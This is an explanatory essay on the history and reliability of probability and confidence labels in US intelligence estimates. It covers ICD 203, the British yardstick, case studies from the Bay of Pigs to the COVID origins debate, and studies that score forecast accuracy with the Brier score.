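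A CIA handbook of June 1975 on Bayesian analysis, a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, reported that analysts used to verbal terms switched to numbers fairly easily, so an inability to think in numbers was probably not the main obstacle. Several analysts in the DIA trial worried that a percentage would suggest more precision than the data, or an analyst's hunch, could justify. Don Mathis, who wrote notices at the time, told Marchio that the percentages "did not always work well". He blamed poor training in some cases and DIA's failure to track the accuracy of its judgments. Without such a record, analysts can't check how many of their 70 percent judgments came true and adjust later estimates.

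Demand was also weaker than the DIA survey suggested. A study published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence in April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found little concern about the existing style, even though people admitted that "probably" and "likely" did not mean the same thing to every reader. Nobody cited the experiments with numerical scales as a model. This is compatible with the DIA survey, which asked people who had just seen percentages whether they were useful. Many said yes, but few readers seem to have cared enough to ask for them elsewhere. The agencies also had congressional investigations, budget cuts and a run of foreign crises to deal with.

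Some offices repeatedly returned to using numerical probabilities. At least four National Intelligence Estimates between 1992 and 1994, including ones on Iraq, Russia and Croatia, gave odds or percentages for key judgments. In his 2014 article, Marchio concluded that Defense Department readers generally supported the use of numbers more than other readers of intelligence did. Confidence ratings took longer to return, partly because "confidence" did not yet have its present meaning.

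### From margins of error to a rating of the evidence

In the 1950s and 1960s, a stated confidence level in an intelligence estimate was usually a margin of error. A 1953 paper on the Soviet bloc's production statistics proposed restating each estimate to show the relative degree of confidence in it. An analyst can say how far off a figure for tons of steel might be, but a margin of error is harder to apply to a judgment that one country will invade another.

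Washington Platt, a retired brigadier general, came closer to the modern distinction in a 1957 book. He wanted analysts to consider the reliability of statements of fact, the precision of numbers, and the probability of estimates and conclusions. The agencies did not build a common standard on his ideas, and official glossaries of the late 1970s and 1980s had no entry for "confidence".

In November 1984 an interagency committee on weapons and space systems, faced with a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, issued a "Confidence Level Table". The table defined each confidence level as a range of probability, so a level gave no separate information about the evidence. The top level, "very high", meant more than 90 percent and included phrases such as "we know" and "virtually certain".

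Explicit ratings of high, moderate and low became more common in the early 2000s, but the agencies had not defined them. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used the ratings without explaining them. After that estimate proved wrong, Congress wrote a standard into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Reviewers were to check whether products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments." Because of the "or," the standard does not clearly require analysts to state both uncertainty and confidence.

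The National Intelligence Council added its explanatory page, "What We Mean When We Say", to an estimate in 2005. Mark Lowenthal, then a vice chairman of the council, later recalled realizing after the Iraq estimate that officials might not understand "high confidence" or "likely", and asking a colleague, Robert Walpole, to write an explanation. Lowenthal thought the page was an intellectual success but wondered whether policymakers ever read it. Kent's critics had raised the same doubt about his table forty years earlier.

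ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in June 2007. It required analysts to indicate their confidence level, explain its basis, and connect it to sources of uncertainty such as gaps in information, but it did not define the levels. ODNI staff drafted standards for assigning uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but the office never approved them as policy, and the agencies wrote their own guidance.

By 2013 senior officials were complaining that they could not make sense of the confidence statements. Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, responded with a memorandum that separated confidence from probability. He defined confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, which mainly reflected how far the analyst trusted the sources. He ordered the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to state the two separately. Other offices could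 still decide whether to use confidence levels at all. Cardillo promised that separation would become the general rule, and the 2015 revision of ICD 203 banned combining the two in one sentence.

The 2015 revision also changed what the analyst was supposed to be confident about, but not consistently. The 2007 directive called for confidence "in analytic judgments", and Cardillo's memorandum described a degree of conviction. The present directive first calls for confidence "in the basis for this judgment", but two sentences later it refers to confidence in "an assessment or judgment". It uses the phrases as if they were interchangeable, although Michael Hayden's strong belief and low rating on the Syrian weapons program showed that they are not.

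### What the National Intelligence University found

The confusion continued after the directive. The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, with information current to April 2019, lists the efforts that followed. In 2016, a working group looked for better ways to convey uncertainty. A contractor reported on confidence levels in January 2017, and the National Intelligence Council and DIA each issued new instructions in 2018.

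The paper found that most agencies agreed on the three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many and what kind of assumptions the analyst had made, how difficult the question was, and whether an adversary might be trying to deceive the analyst. An analyst with two excellent sources on a very hard question could reasonably write "high" under one agency's guidance and "moderate" under another's. A reader who compared the two reports would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about the evidence.

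The paper says that "moderate" looked like the default but gives no count, so the remark is best read as the impression of people who worked closely with the system. Analysts would be tempted to choose "moderate" because that rating rarely embarrasses anyone.

Readers were confused too, especially when a report put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. The paper cites comments that ODNI collected on coverage of the Russia–Ukraine crisis in October 2014, more than a year after Cardillo's memorandum. Analysts argued about the distinction between likelihood and confidence on internal discussion boards. One suggested that they were trying to use a single scale to communicate concepts that needed at least two.

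The paper's four options were to reinforce, refine or replace the confidence levels, or to do nothing. To reinforce them, the agencies would revise ICD 203 and their own rules so that everyone used the same definitions. The paper called for a trial before anything became final, with a real possibility that the agencies would reject the result. Refining the levels would take more work. Confidence levels came from statistics, where formulas support them, but the agencies had applied the words to qualitative judgments without the formulas. Refined levels would have to show how an analyst gets from the information to the rating.

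The authors doubted the concept itself. They asked readers to choose among the options in a short survey and planned a second paper on the answers.

The case for "reinforce" is better than they allow. Agencies that use different criteria will confuse readers even if the underlying concept is sound, so their evidence cannot show whether the criteria or the concept caused the confusion. A trial with common definitions would help to separate the two causes. If trained analysts given the same file still chose different levels, the agencies would have a much stronger reason to refine or replace the concept.

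### The British yardstick

Countries divide the probability scale differently, which is another problem for readers who work with allies. British analysts use the probability yardstick, which has seven terms and looks much like the scale in ICD 203. British agencies have generally printed the ranges below.

| UK term | UK range | ICD 203 term for the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | almost no chance |
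| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | very unlikely |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | unlikely |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | unlikely (to 45%), then roughly even chance |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | likely |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | very likely |
| Almost certain | 95% and above | almost certain |

The two scales agree closely at the ends but differ in the middle. An event with a 42 percent chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. An official who saw both phrases might think that the allies had different evidence. Kent had also warned in 1964 against attaching adjectives to "possibility", as "realistic possibility" does.

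The British yardstick has gaps between its terms, as Kent's table did, so an analyst at 77 percent has to move down to "likely" or up to "highly likely". The gaps make neighboring terms easier to tell apart but leave some estimates without a word. The American bands are continuous, but they exaggerate small differences at the boundaries, where analysts at 79 and 81 percent use different terms. Neither design helps a reader who doesn't know which country's table applies. Printing the percentage next to the term would solve that problem in both systems.

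British analysts share a definition of confidence that includes how volatile the subject is, while the American directive, ICD 203, does not define its confidence levels. An assessment of a fast-moving crisis based on good sources might therefore be rated "low" confidence in Britain and "moderate" in the United States.

### Checking compliance

The 2004 law required ODNI to assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence was timely, objective and consistent with proper analytic standards. ICD 203 implements this through reviews. Each agency must evaluate its own products against the standards and report every year. ODNI also runs periodic reviews on subjects it selects each year, and prepares the findings for Congress and the agencies concerned.

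The directive doesn't require anyone to publish these results, so outsiders have little evidence to check the former analyst's impression, in The Cipher Brief, that only a tiny share of assessments used the official framework. A published count of how many major judgments carried a likelihood term, and how many confidence levels came with an explanation, would settle much of that question without revealing secrets.

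Rojas, in an officer's paper hosted by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raises the different objection that no common standard governs how rigorous an analysis must be before publication, though the law provides for spot checks afterward. Analysts routinely use standard language for likelihood and confidence, but readers learn little about how carefully they did the work, and a polished product can make the analysis look more rigorous than it was. On this view, a confidence level is only as reliable as the process behind it, and a reviewer who sees the finished text may not be able to judge that process.

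Compliance is also a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose an analyst writes "likely" a hundred times, always with a clear explanation and a separate confidence level, and thirty of the events happen. A reviewer who checks only the wording would find no fault, although "likely" means that between 55 and 80 of the events should have happened. ICD 203 lists accuracy among its standards and calls for clear judgments partly so that someone can assess them later. But assessing them takes a record of outcomes, which reviews of wording don't provide and which DIA did not consistently keep in the 1970s. Confidence levels are even harder to check. An evaluator can only see whether high-confidence judgments turn out to be better supported, or change less, than low-confidence ones.

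A National Research Council report urged the agencies to evaluate their current and proposed procedures empirically, under normal working conditions as far as possible, so they would know how much to trust each procedure and where to improve it. The agencies' histories and directives contain very little such evidence about the labels. They document what officials ordered and what some readers thought of it.

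### A second revision

According to Marchio, ODNI was considering whether to revise ICD 203 again as of September 2025, and the treatment of uncertainty was a major part of the discussion. One idea was to use color and shading to show how uncertain each judgment was. Readers might understand a graphic more easily than a paragraph of caveats, but the colors and shading would need to be defined. A pale box could mean an improbable event or a poorly supported judgment, and readers already confuse the two when they are described in words.

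The office that would carry out any revision has since been unsettled. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) described a reorganization in October that gave more authority to Trent Maul, head of ODNI's analytic work, amid strained relations with the CIA and the White House. In November, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council, which first defined the three confidence levels for its readers. A scheme launched now could lose its sponsors as quickly as DIA's did. The Senate committee's bill to write ICD 203 into law would offer some protection, but unless Congress also defined the confidence levels, it would fix in law a label that the agencies have never agreed how to assign.

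## Intelligence estimates in which the labels mattered

Debates about estimative language usually rely on a handful of estimates, most of them famous because they failed or because politicians fought over them, and these are a poor sample. Suppose analysts wrote "almost certain" about 1,000 events and 970 of them happened, which is consistent with ICD 203's definition of the term. A historian who studied only the 30 failures would conclude that the term was worthless. A single case can show that a phrase misled someone, and sometimes how, but not how often that happens. It can seldom show that a better label would have changed a leader's decision.

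### A fair chance at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the new Kennedy administration was considering a CIA plan to land a small force of Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, evaluated the plan that February and wrote that its timely execution had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

The Joint Chiefs privately gave the plan to invade Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Their report to Kennedy called this "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on April 17, 1961, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Gray came to believe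 that his vague wording had enabled a strategic blunder, and Kennedy resented his advisers for not expressing their doubts more clearly. Under ICD 203, an analyst would call a 30 percent chance "unlikely".

The phrase was one line in a long memorandum that also contained both encouraging and cautionary judgments. The chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the landing's chances of initial military success, which may have influenced how Kennedy read the rest. They also warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* treats the "fair chance" as conditional on significant local support within the first two days. If the 30 percent also assumed that support, the plan's overall chance of success was below 30 percent.

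The chiefs even included a rough confidence statement, saying that their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on "second and third hand reports", and they recommended sending officers to check. When Kennedy discussed the evaluation with his advisers on February 8, he concentrated on a fallback option in case the landing failed, so he can hardly have thought success was assured.

The plan also changed after the chiefs evaluated it. They had assessed a landing near hills where defeated exiles could join guerrilla bands. In March, planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, where swamps lay between the beaches and the mountains. The 30 percent estimate therefore did not apply to the invasion that took place.

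The figure and Gray's explanation both come from a 1979 book, for which Gray was recalling events from 16 years earlier. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it (hindsight bias), and a private estimate of 30 percent makes the chiefs look wiser than their memorandum does. The case is still good evidence that "a fair chance" could reach a reader without conveying any particular odds, but it is much weaker evidence that "30 percent" would have stopped the invasion.

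### High confidence in Iraq's weapons

The Bay of Pigs memorandum had no standard labels. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons listed judgments under high, moderate and low confidence but did not define those levels.

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, that it possessed chemical and biological weapons, and that the United States was failing to detect parts of the programs. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program. The low-confidence entries were unanswered questions, such as "when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction" and whether he would secretly attack the US homeland. Readers could not tell what answer the analysts had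 low confidence in.

The estimate was also vague about probability. Analysts wrote "we assess" that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents, and "we judge" that every key part of its biological weapons program was active. Friedman and colleagues note that such verbs show little more than that a statement is uncertain and probably true. The probability could be anywhere from 51 to 99 percent. The CIA's public version, issued the same month, dropped many of these verbs, so the judgments read like established facts.

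After the 2003 invasion, US inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. The main high-confidence judgments were wrong. The third was also badly reasoned, because analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

Even well-supported judgments are sometimes wrong, so an error alone does not prove that the confidence level was too high. The better criticism is that analysts could have known in 2002 that much of their case was circumstantial and that they were interpreting it in light of Saddam Hussein's past behavior. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Michael Morell, the CIA official who was later cautious about Abbottabad. He thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, more than reaching the wrong conclusion.

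If they had asked, the analysts might have written that Iraq very likely had chemical weapons, but that they had low confidence in the basis for this judgment. The judgment would still have been wrong, but the confidence level would have accurately described the evidence. No one can know whether it would have affected the decision to invade. Bush did treat low confidence as an obstacle to striking the Syrian reactor in 2007, but that was after the Iraq failure.

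### One conclusion about Iran, several confidence levels

The November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program defined the confidence levels, and the agencies divided their main conclusion into parts and rated each one separately.

| Part of the conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire weapons program (view of the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council) | Moderate |
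| Iran had not restarted the program as of mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |

This was an improvement on 2002, because an official could see that the evidence for the halt was better than the evidence that it had continued. But none of the five parts carried a likelihood term, and the last rating was not one of the three levels the council had defined. The council explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", as Friedman and colleagues point out. Elsewhere, analysts had "moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. ICD 203 later banned combining a confidence level and a likelihood term in one sentence like this.

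Most public attention went to the first line of the table. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded the enrichment Iran had declared as civilian. Making the fuel is the hardest part of building a bomb, so Iran could halt the "program" and still get closer to having one. Many readers missed this, and the public debate was about a broader claim than the one the estimate had made with high confidence. Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands militarily.

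The 2007 ratings proved fairly accurate. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterward, with no credible sign of any after 2009. The high-confidence judgment was right, and the doubt about whether everything had stopped was justified. But the intelligence agencies had also said with high confidence in 2005 that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and in 2007 they said they did not know whether it currently intended to. An assessment of how reliable "high confidence" is would therefore depend on which of the two estimates was used.

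### The odds on Abbottabad

Advisers gave President Obama estimates ranging from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. They were all judging the same fact, which US forces soon settled when they raided the compound in May 2011 and found him there.

Finding bin Laden was some evidence that the adviser at 95 percent had judged better than the skeptics, but not nearly enough to choose between two forecasters, because an event with a 40 percent chance still happens two times in five. Suppose that either 95 or 40 percent was the correct reading of the evidence, and that beforehand the two seemed equally likely to be correct. Finding bin Laden then raises the chance that 95 percent was correct from 50 to about 70 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40)).

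If the compound had been empty, the chance that the 95 percent estimate was correct would have fallen to about 8 percent. People would probably have cited the raid as a standard example of overconfidence and said that Obama should have acted on his own, more sober estimate of roughly even odds. Yet the evidence available before the raid would have been the same. Hindsight distorts case studies because the outcome affects whether the boldest estimate looks insightful or reckless.

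### What Putin wanted

The agencies' disagreement in the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election is much harder to interpret than the Abbottabad figures, which could at least be compared with one another.

ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) contains an assessment by the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The three agencies had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign to undermine faith in US democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he and his government had "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

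It is unclear whether the NSA thought the judgment was less likely to be true or only less well supported. The annex included a seven-step probability scale, but Friedman and colleagues note that the key judgments used none of its terms. The CIA has since disclosed the three reasons that the NSA and a few other participants gave for their discomfort. Two of them, a limited number of sources and a lack of corroboration, concern the evidence. The third, "the possibility for an alternative judgment", sounds more like a doubt about whether the judgment was true.

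In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of the assessment. He had long challenged the agencies' work on Russia (Stars and Stripes, 2025), though the CIA (2025) said he had given the job to experienced career staff. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concluded that the "aspired" judgment had not merited high confidence. The judgment relied on one highly classified report, and a senior operations officer said of a key clause in that report that "five people read it five ways". The drafters had also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The reviewers thought the NSA's "moderate" confidence fitted the standards better. They did not dispute the classified report's credibility, and they called the overall assessment defensible.

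The Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee had already taken a more favorable view. In the fourth volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, it found that the differing confidence levels were "justified and properly represented" and that officials on both sides had defended their positions reasonably.

Much of this disagreement is about what "high" confidence means. Under the definition in the 2007 Iran estimate, high-quality information was enough, so a single excellent source could support the rating. According to the CIA reviewers, the annex to the classified 2016 assessment said that high confidence generally meant high-quality information "from multiple sources". The reviewers have the better case under that definition. The drafters could reply that the behavior of Russian officials and state media also supported the judgment, but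 the reviewers considered this a sensible inference, not a second source. Their argument doesn't depend on Ratcliffe's motives, but they worked from CIA materials and did not coordinate their findings with the other agencies.

The press reported the review in opposite ways. TRT World ran a Reuters story, *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025), with a headline noting that the agency did not dispute the conclusion. The Washington Times (2025) led with the CIA's criticism of how the agencies had reached it. Both reports were accurate, because the first was about whether the judgment was true and the second was about how well the evidence supported it. Nobody has established what Putin privately hoped for, so neither confidence level can yet be checked against an outcome.

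### The origin of COVID-19

US agencies also disagreed about how the COVID-19 pandemic began, and here they reached opposite conclusions from largely the same evidence.

| Who | When | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | 2021 | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| FBI | 2021 | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory incident | Low |
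| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related incident | Low |

The CIA had been undecided. When it changed its position, it cited the existing reporting and said that both explanations remained plausible.

If a natural origin and a laboratory accident are the only possibilities, "more likely" means only that an agency puts the probability above 50 percent. The CIA might put a laboratory origin at 51 percent and the National Intelligence Council at 49 percent, which is almost agreement, or they might be at 80 and 20 percent. The confidence levels don't distinguish these cases, because two agencies with low confidence could hold either pair of figures. Counting the agencies on each side, as press accounts often do, is therefore misleading. A percentage from each agency would show how far apart they are.

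ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists a further set of records that Tulsi Gabbard, then the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, released on June 18, 2026. They included a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, Livermore concluded that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus had been present at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That finding shows only that an accident was possible, in Sherman Kent's sense of the word. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that ODNI described the assessment as giving equal weight to the laboratory and natural theories.

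An announcement in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described research at the Wuhan institute as "widely viewed as the source" of an unintentional leak. This wording gives neither a probability nor a confidence level. It also conceals the disagreement among the agencies, which was continuing, according to The Statesman.

Outsiders still have little way to judge who is right. Kamb's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* says ODNI published its last public report on COVID's origins in June 2023. In late November 2026, Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* reported that a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence was disputing ODNI's claim that it could not release more. He said the reports had remained readable after redaction. Kamb's employer, U.S. Right to Know, has sued for these records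 and so has a stake in the dispute, but its complaint is fair, because the public has seen agencies change their labels without seeing most of their reasoning.

### "Low confidence" as a rebuttal

On June 22, 2025, US forces struck Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump announced that Iran's main enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later, CNN and the New York Times reported that DIA had judged in a preliminary assessment that the strikes set Iran's program back by only a few months.

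The first press accounts called the finding preliminary. The confidence level became prominent the next day, when officials used it to discredit the assessment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that the report was low-confidence, and the White House called it flatly wrong. DIA also described it as preliminary and low-confidence, and said nobody had yet been able to examine the sites.

DIA's low-confidence label was reasonable because its analysts were judging damage to underground halls within days of the bombing, and better information was likely to arrive. The label meant that officials should expect the estimate to change, possibly in either direction. It was not evidence that the damage was greater than DIA thought. Trump had declared the sites obliterated on the night of the strikes, when there was even less evidence, without giving a confidence level. Officials in 2025 cited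 low confidence as a reason to reject DIA's judgment, although officials explaining the al-Kibar assessment seventeen years earlier had insisted that low confidence did not mean they doubted theirs.

Ratcliffe then announced that credible intelligence, including new information from a historically reliable source, showed that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities and that rebuilding them would take years. He gave no confidence level either. In early July the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by one to two years.

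These statements conflict less than they seem to, because "set back" can mean at least two things. Rebuilding a destroyed enrichment plant might take years, while a country with surviving centrifuges and a hidden stock of enriched uranium might need only months to resume work toward a bomb. Neither the press reports nor the officials' replies made clear which meaning applied. For the rest of 2025, international inspectors could not visit the bombed enrichment plants or verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, so they could not determine how soon Iran could resume work toward a bomb.

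## Studies of how accurate labeled forecasts were

Measuring how often "likely" judgments come true requires collecting hundreds of forecasts made in the ordinary course of work and recording what happened. Intelligence agencies rarely do this. In one exception, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored about six years of forecasts from a division of the Canadian government and found them surprisingly accurate. Studies of American reports and of officials' own estimates have had less favorable results, though the reasons are not obvious.

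### Scoring a set of forecasts

A hypothetical analyst makes 20 forecasts. She gives ten events a 75 percent chance, and nine of them happen. She gives the other ten a 25 percent chance, and one of them happens.

The usual measure of her accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared difference for a 75 percent forecast is (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625, if the event happens and 0.75², or 0.5625, if it doesn't. Her score, the average of these differences, is 0.1125. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered "50 percent" every time would score 0.25.

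The score depends partly on how predictable the events were, so researchers split it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance is the base rate (the share of events that happened) multiplied by one minus the base rate. A forecaster who gave the base rate as the probability every time would get exactly this score. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the base rate and how often events assigned the same probability happened. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and how often events assigned that probability happened.

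| | Invented analyst | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.240 |
| Discrimination (subtract) | (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 | 0.182 |
| Calibration error (add) | (0.75 − 0.9)² = 0.0225 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.1125 | 0.074 |

The invented analyst's probabilities understated how well she could tell the two groups apart. If she had said 90 and 10 percent, her calibration error would have been zero and her score 0.09. Researchers call her underconfident, meaning that her probabilities were too close to 50 percent, whereas an overconfident forecaster's are too close to 0 or 100 percent. Neither term refers to an analyst's confidence level.

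### Six years of Canadian forecasts

The Canadian forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the government's strategic analysis unit. In internal versions of their reports, they rated the probability of each forecast from 0 to 10. One forecast was that it was "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. The finished reports left out the numbers. Two outside experts later determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

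Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. The variance of 0.240 means that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the events happened. The analysts' discrimination of 0.182 was 76 percent of the maximum possible. The calibration error of 0.016 is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so the two typically differed by about 13 percentage points, the square root of that error. The overall score of 0.074 is the variance minus the discrimination plus the calibration error.

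A cruder measure counts any forecast above 50 percent as a "yes" and any other as a "no". By that measure, the analysts were right 94 percent of the time.

Most of the analysts' calibration error was underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were about 8 percentage points too close to 50 percent, and the gap was larger on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to caution, since analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers. But the analysts made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent, so they were not simply playing safe.

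An office that knows it is underconfident can adjust its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes converted each probability to odds and raised the odds to the power 2.2. A 75 percent forecast has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92 percent. This cut the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from about 13 points to about 4. A simpler version, which used only the numbers on the office's own scale, changed 75 percent to 90 percent and 25 percent to 10 percent, and did nearly as well.

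The simpler version also changed 90 percent to 100 percent, which seems unwise because a reader told that something is certain has no reason to prepare for the alternative. Mandel and Barnes chose the power of 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the correction, and they warn that readers who have already learned to allow for the analysts' caution would correct twice.

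The scores leave out about a third of the division's 2,315 unconditional forecasts. About 16 percent had no number because the analysts had used words too vague to translate into one, such as "could" or "might". About 20 percent of the rest had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was imprecise. The Brier score rose to 0.097 when Mandel and Barnes counted the unnumbered forecasts as 50 percent, and to 0.090 when they instead gave the unclear outcomes values between 0 and 1. Both are still good scores, but we can't measure a forecast's accuracy if nobody can say what would have made it wrong.

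Mandel and Barnes extended the work to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). After translating the verbal terms into numbers, they could score 2,013 of these, and again found good discrimination, good calibration and underconfidence. They also checked whether the analysts had done well only because the questions were easy. If so, the forecasts that the analysts were nearly sure about should have been the best at separating events from non-events, but they were somewhat worse. Mandel and Barnes could not score the other 1,609 forecasts, or 44 percent, so an office's excellent accuracy record can leave out many of the forecasts it gives its readers.

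These scores are also based on the probabilities the analysts meant to convey. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalyzed the Canadian data and found that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the verbal terms.

### Phoenix and St. Louis

Mandel and Barnes contrasted their Canadian analysts with the political experts in a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts' forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Tetlock's experts were also overconfident.

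In their commentary *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) question the comparison between the Canadian analysts and the experts Tetlock had studied. Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and often forecast five or more years ahead, whereas the analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 96 percent of which covered less than a year. Over comparable periods, the best volunteer teams in a forecasting tournament that Tetlock and Mellers helped run had Brier scores similar to the Canadians'.

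Accuracy scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. It is easier to get a good score for forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, than in St. Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were nearly certain and right. Experts rated 55 percent of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the events, when it is hard to remember how uncertain things had looked. Tetlock and Mellers ask what those questions were being compared with.

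They also object that the Brier score treats errors of the same size alike, whatever their consequences. A forecaster whose only error was missing the start of a world war would have a very good score. For an agency whose main job is to warn, a good average can hide a failure on the most important forecast.

The commentary narrows the Canadian result without undermining it. The conclusion applies to one division, working under review, on questions that mostly resolved within a year. These conditions are fairly normal for an intelligence office, so the study is more useful as a guide to such offices than to human foresight in general.

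### American reports

US reports rarely give numerical probabilities, so researchers have had to infer them. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) asked several people to read a report and estimate the probability that its wording implied for each event. Other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, judged what had happened. Two of the ten reports were the declassified key judgments of National Intelligence Estimates, but the other eight came from commercial publishers.

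Events forecast in stronger wording happened more often. Readers inferred a probability of about 80 percent for 34 of the 144 forecasts, and 28 of those events, or 82 percent, happened. Of the 15 events with an inferred probability of 60 percent, 7 happened, or 47 percent. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the wording was informative.

A later study of classified reports was much less encouraging. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded US reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports inferred the forecasts' probabilities. Other intelligence staff bet points on the same questions in an internal prediction market, where the price serves as the group's estimate.

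| Probability | Inferred from reports: questions | Share that happened | Prediction market: questions | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

The probabilities that the five analysts inferred from the reports were much too high. Events rated at 60 to 80 percent happened only a third of the time. The market's forecasts were closer to the truth by an average of 11 percentage points, but they were also poorly calibrated.

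In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) disputes that these figures measure the reports' accuracy. The five readers had to forecast each question themselves before inferring the report's forecast. The two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.52, which suggests that the readers partly substituted their own views. Their own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, while the probabilities they attributed to the reports scored 0.252. On this reading, much of the reports' apparent inaccuracy came from the difficulty of turning their wording into numbers.

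The correlation alone doesn't prove Mandel's claim, because readers and authors who follow the same events would often agree even if the readers inferred the authors' meaning perfectly. But other results support it. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, the readers' inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more, so at least one reader must have been far from what the authors meant.

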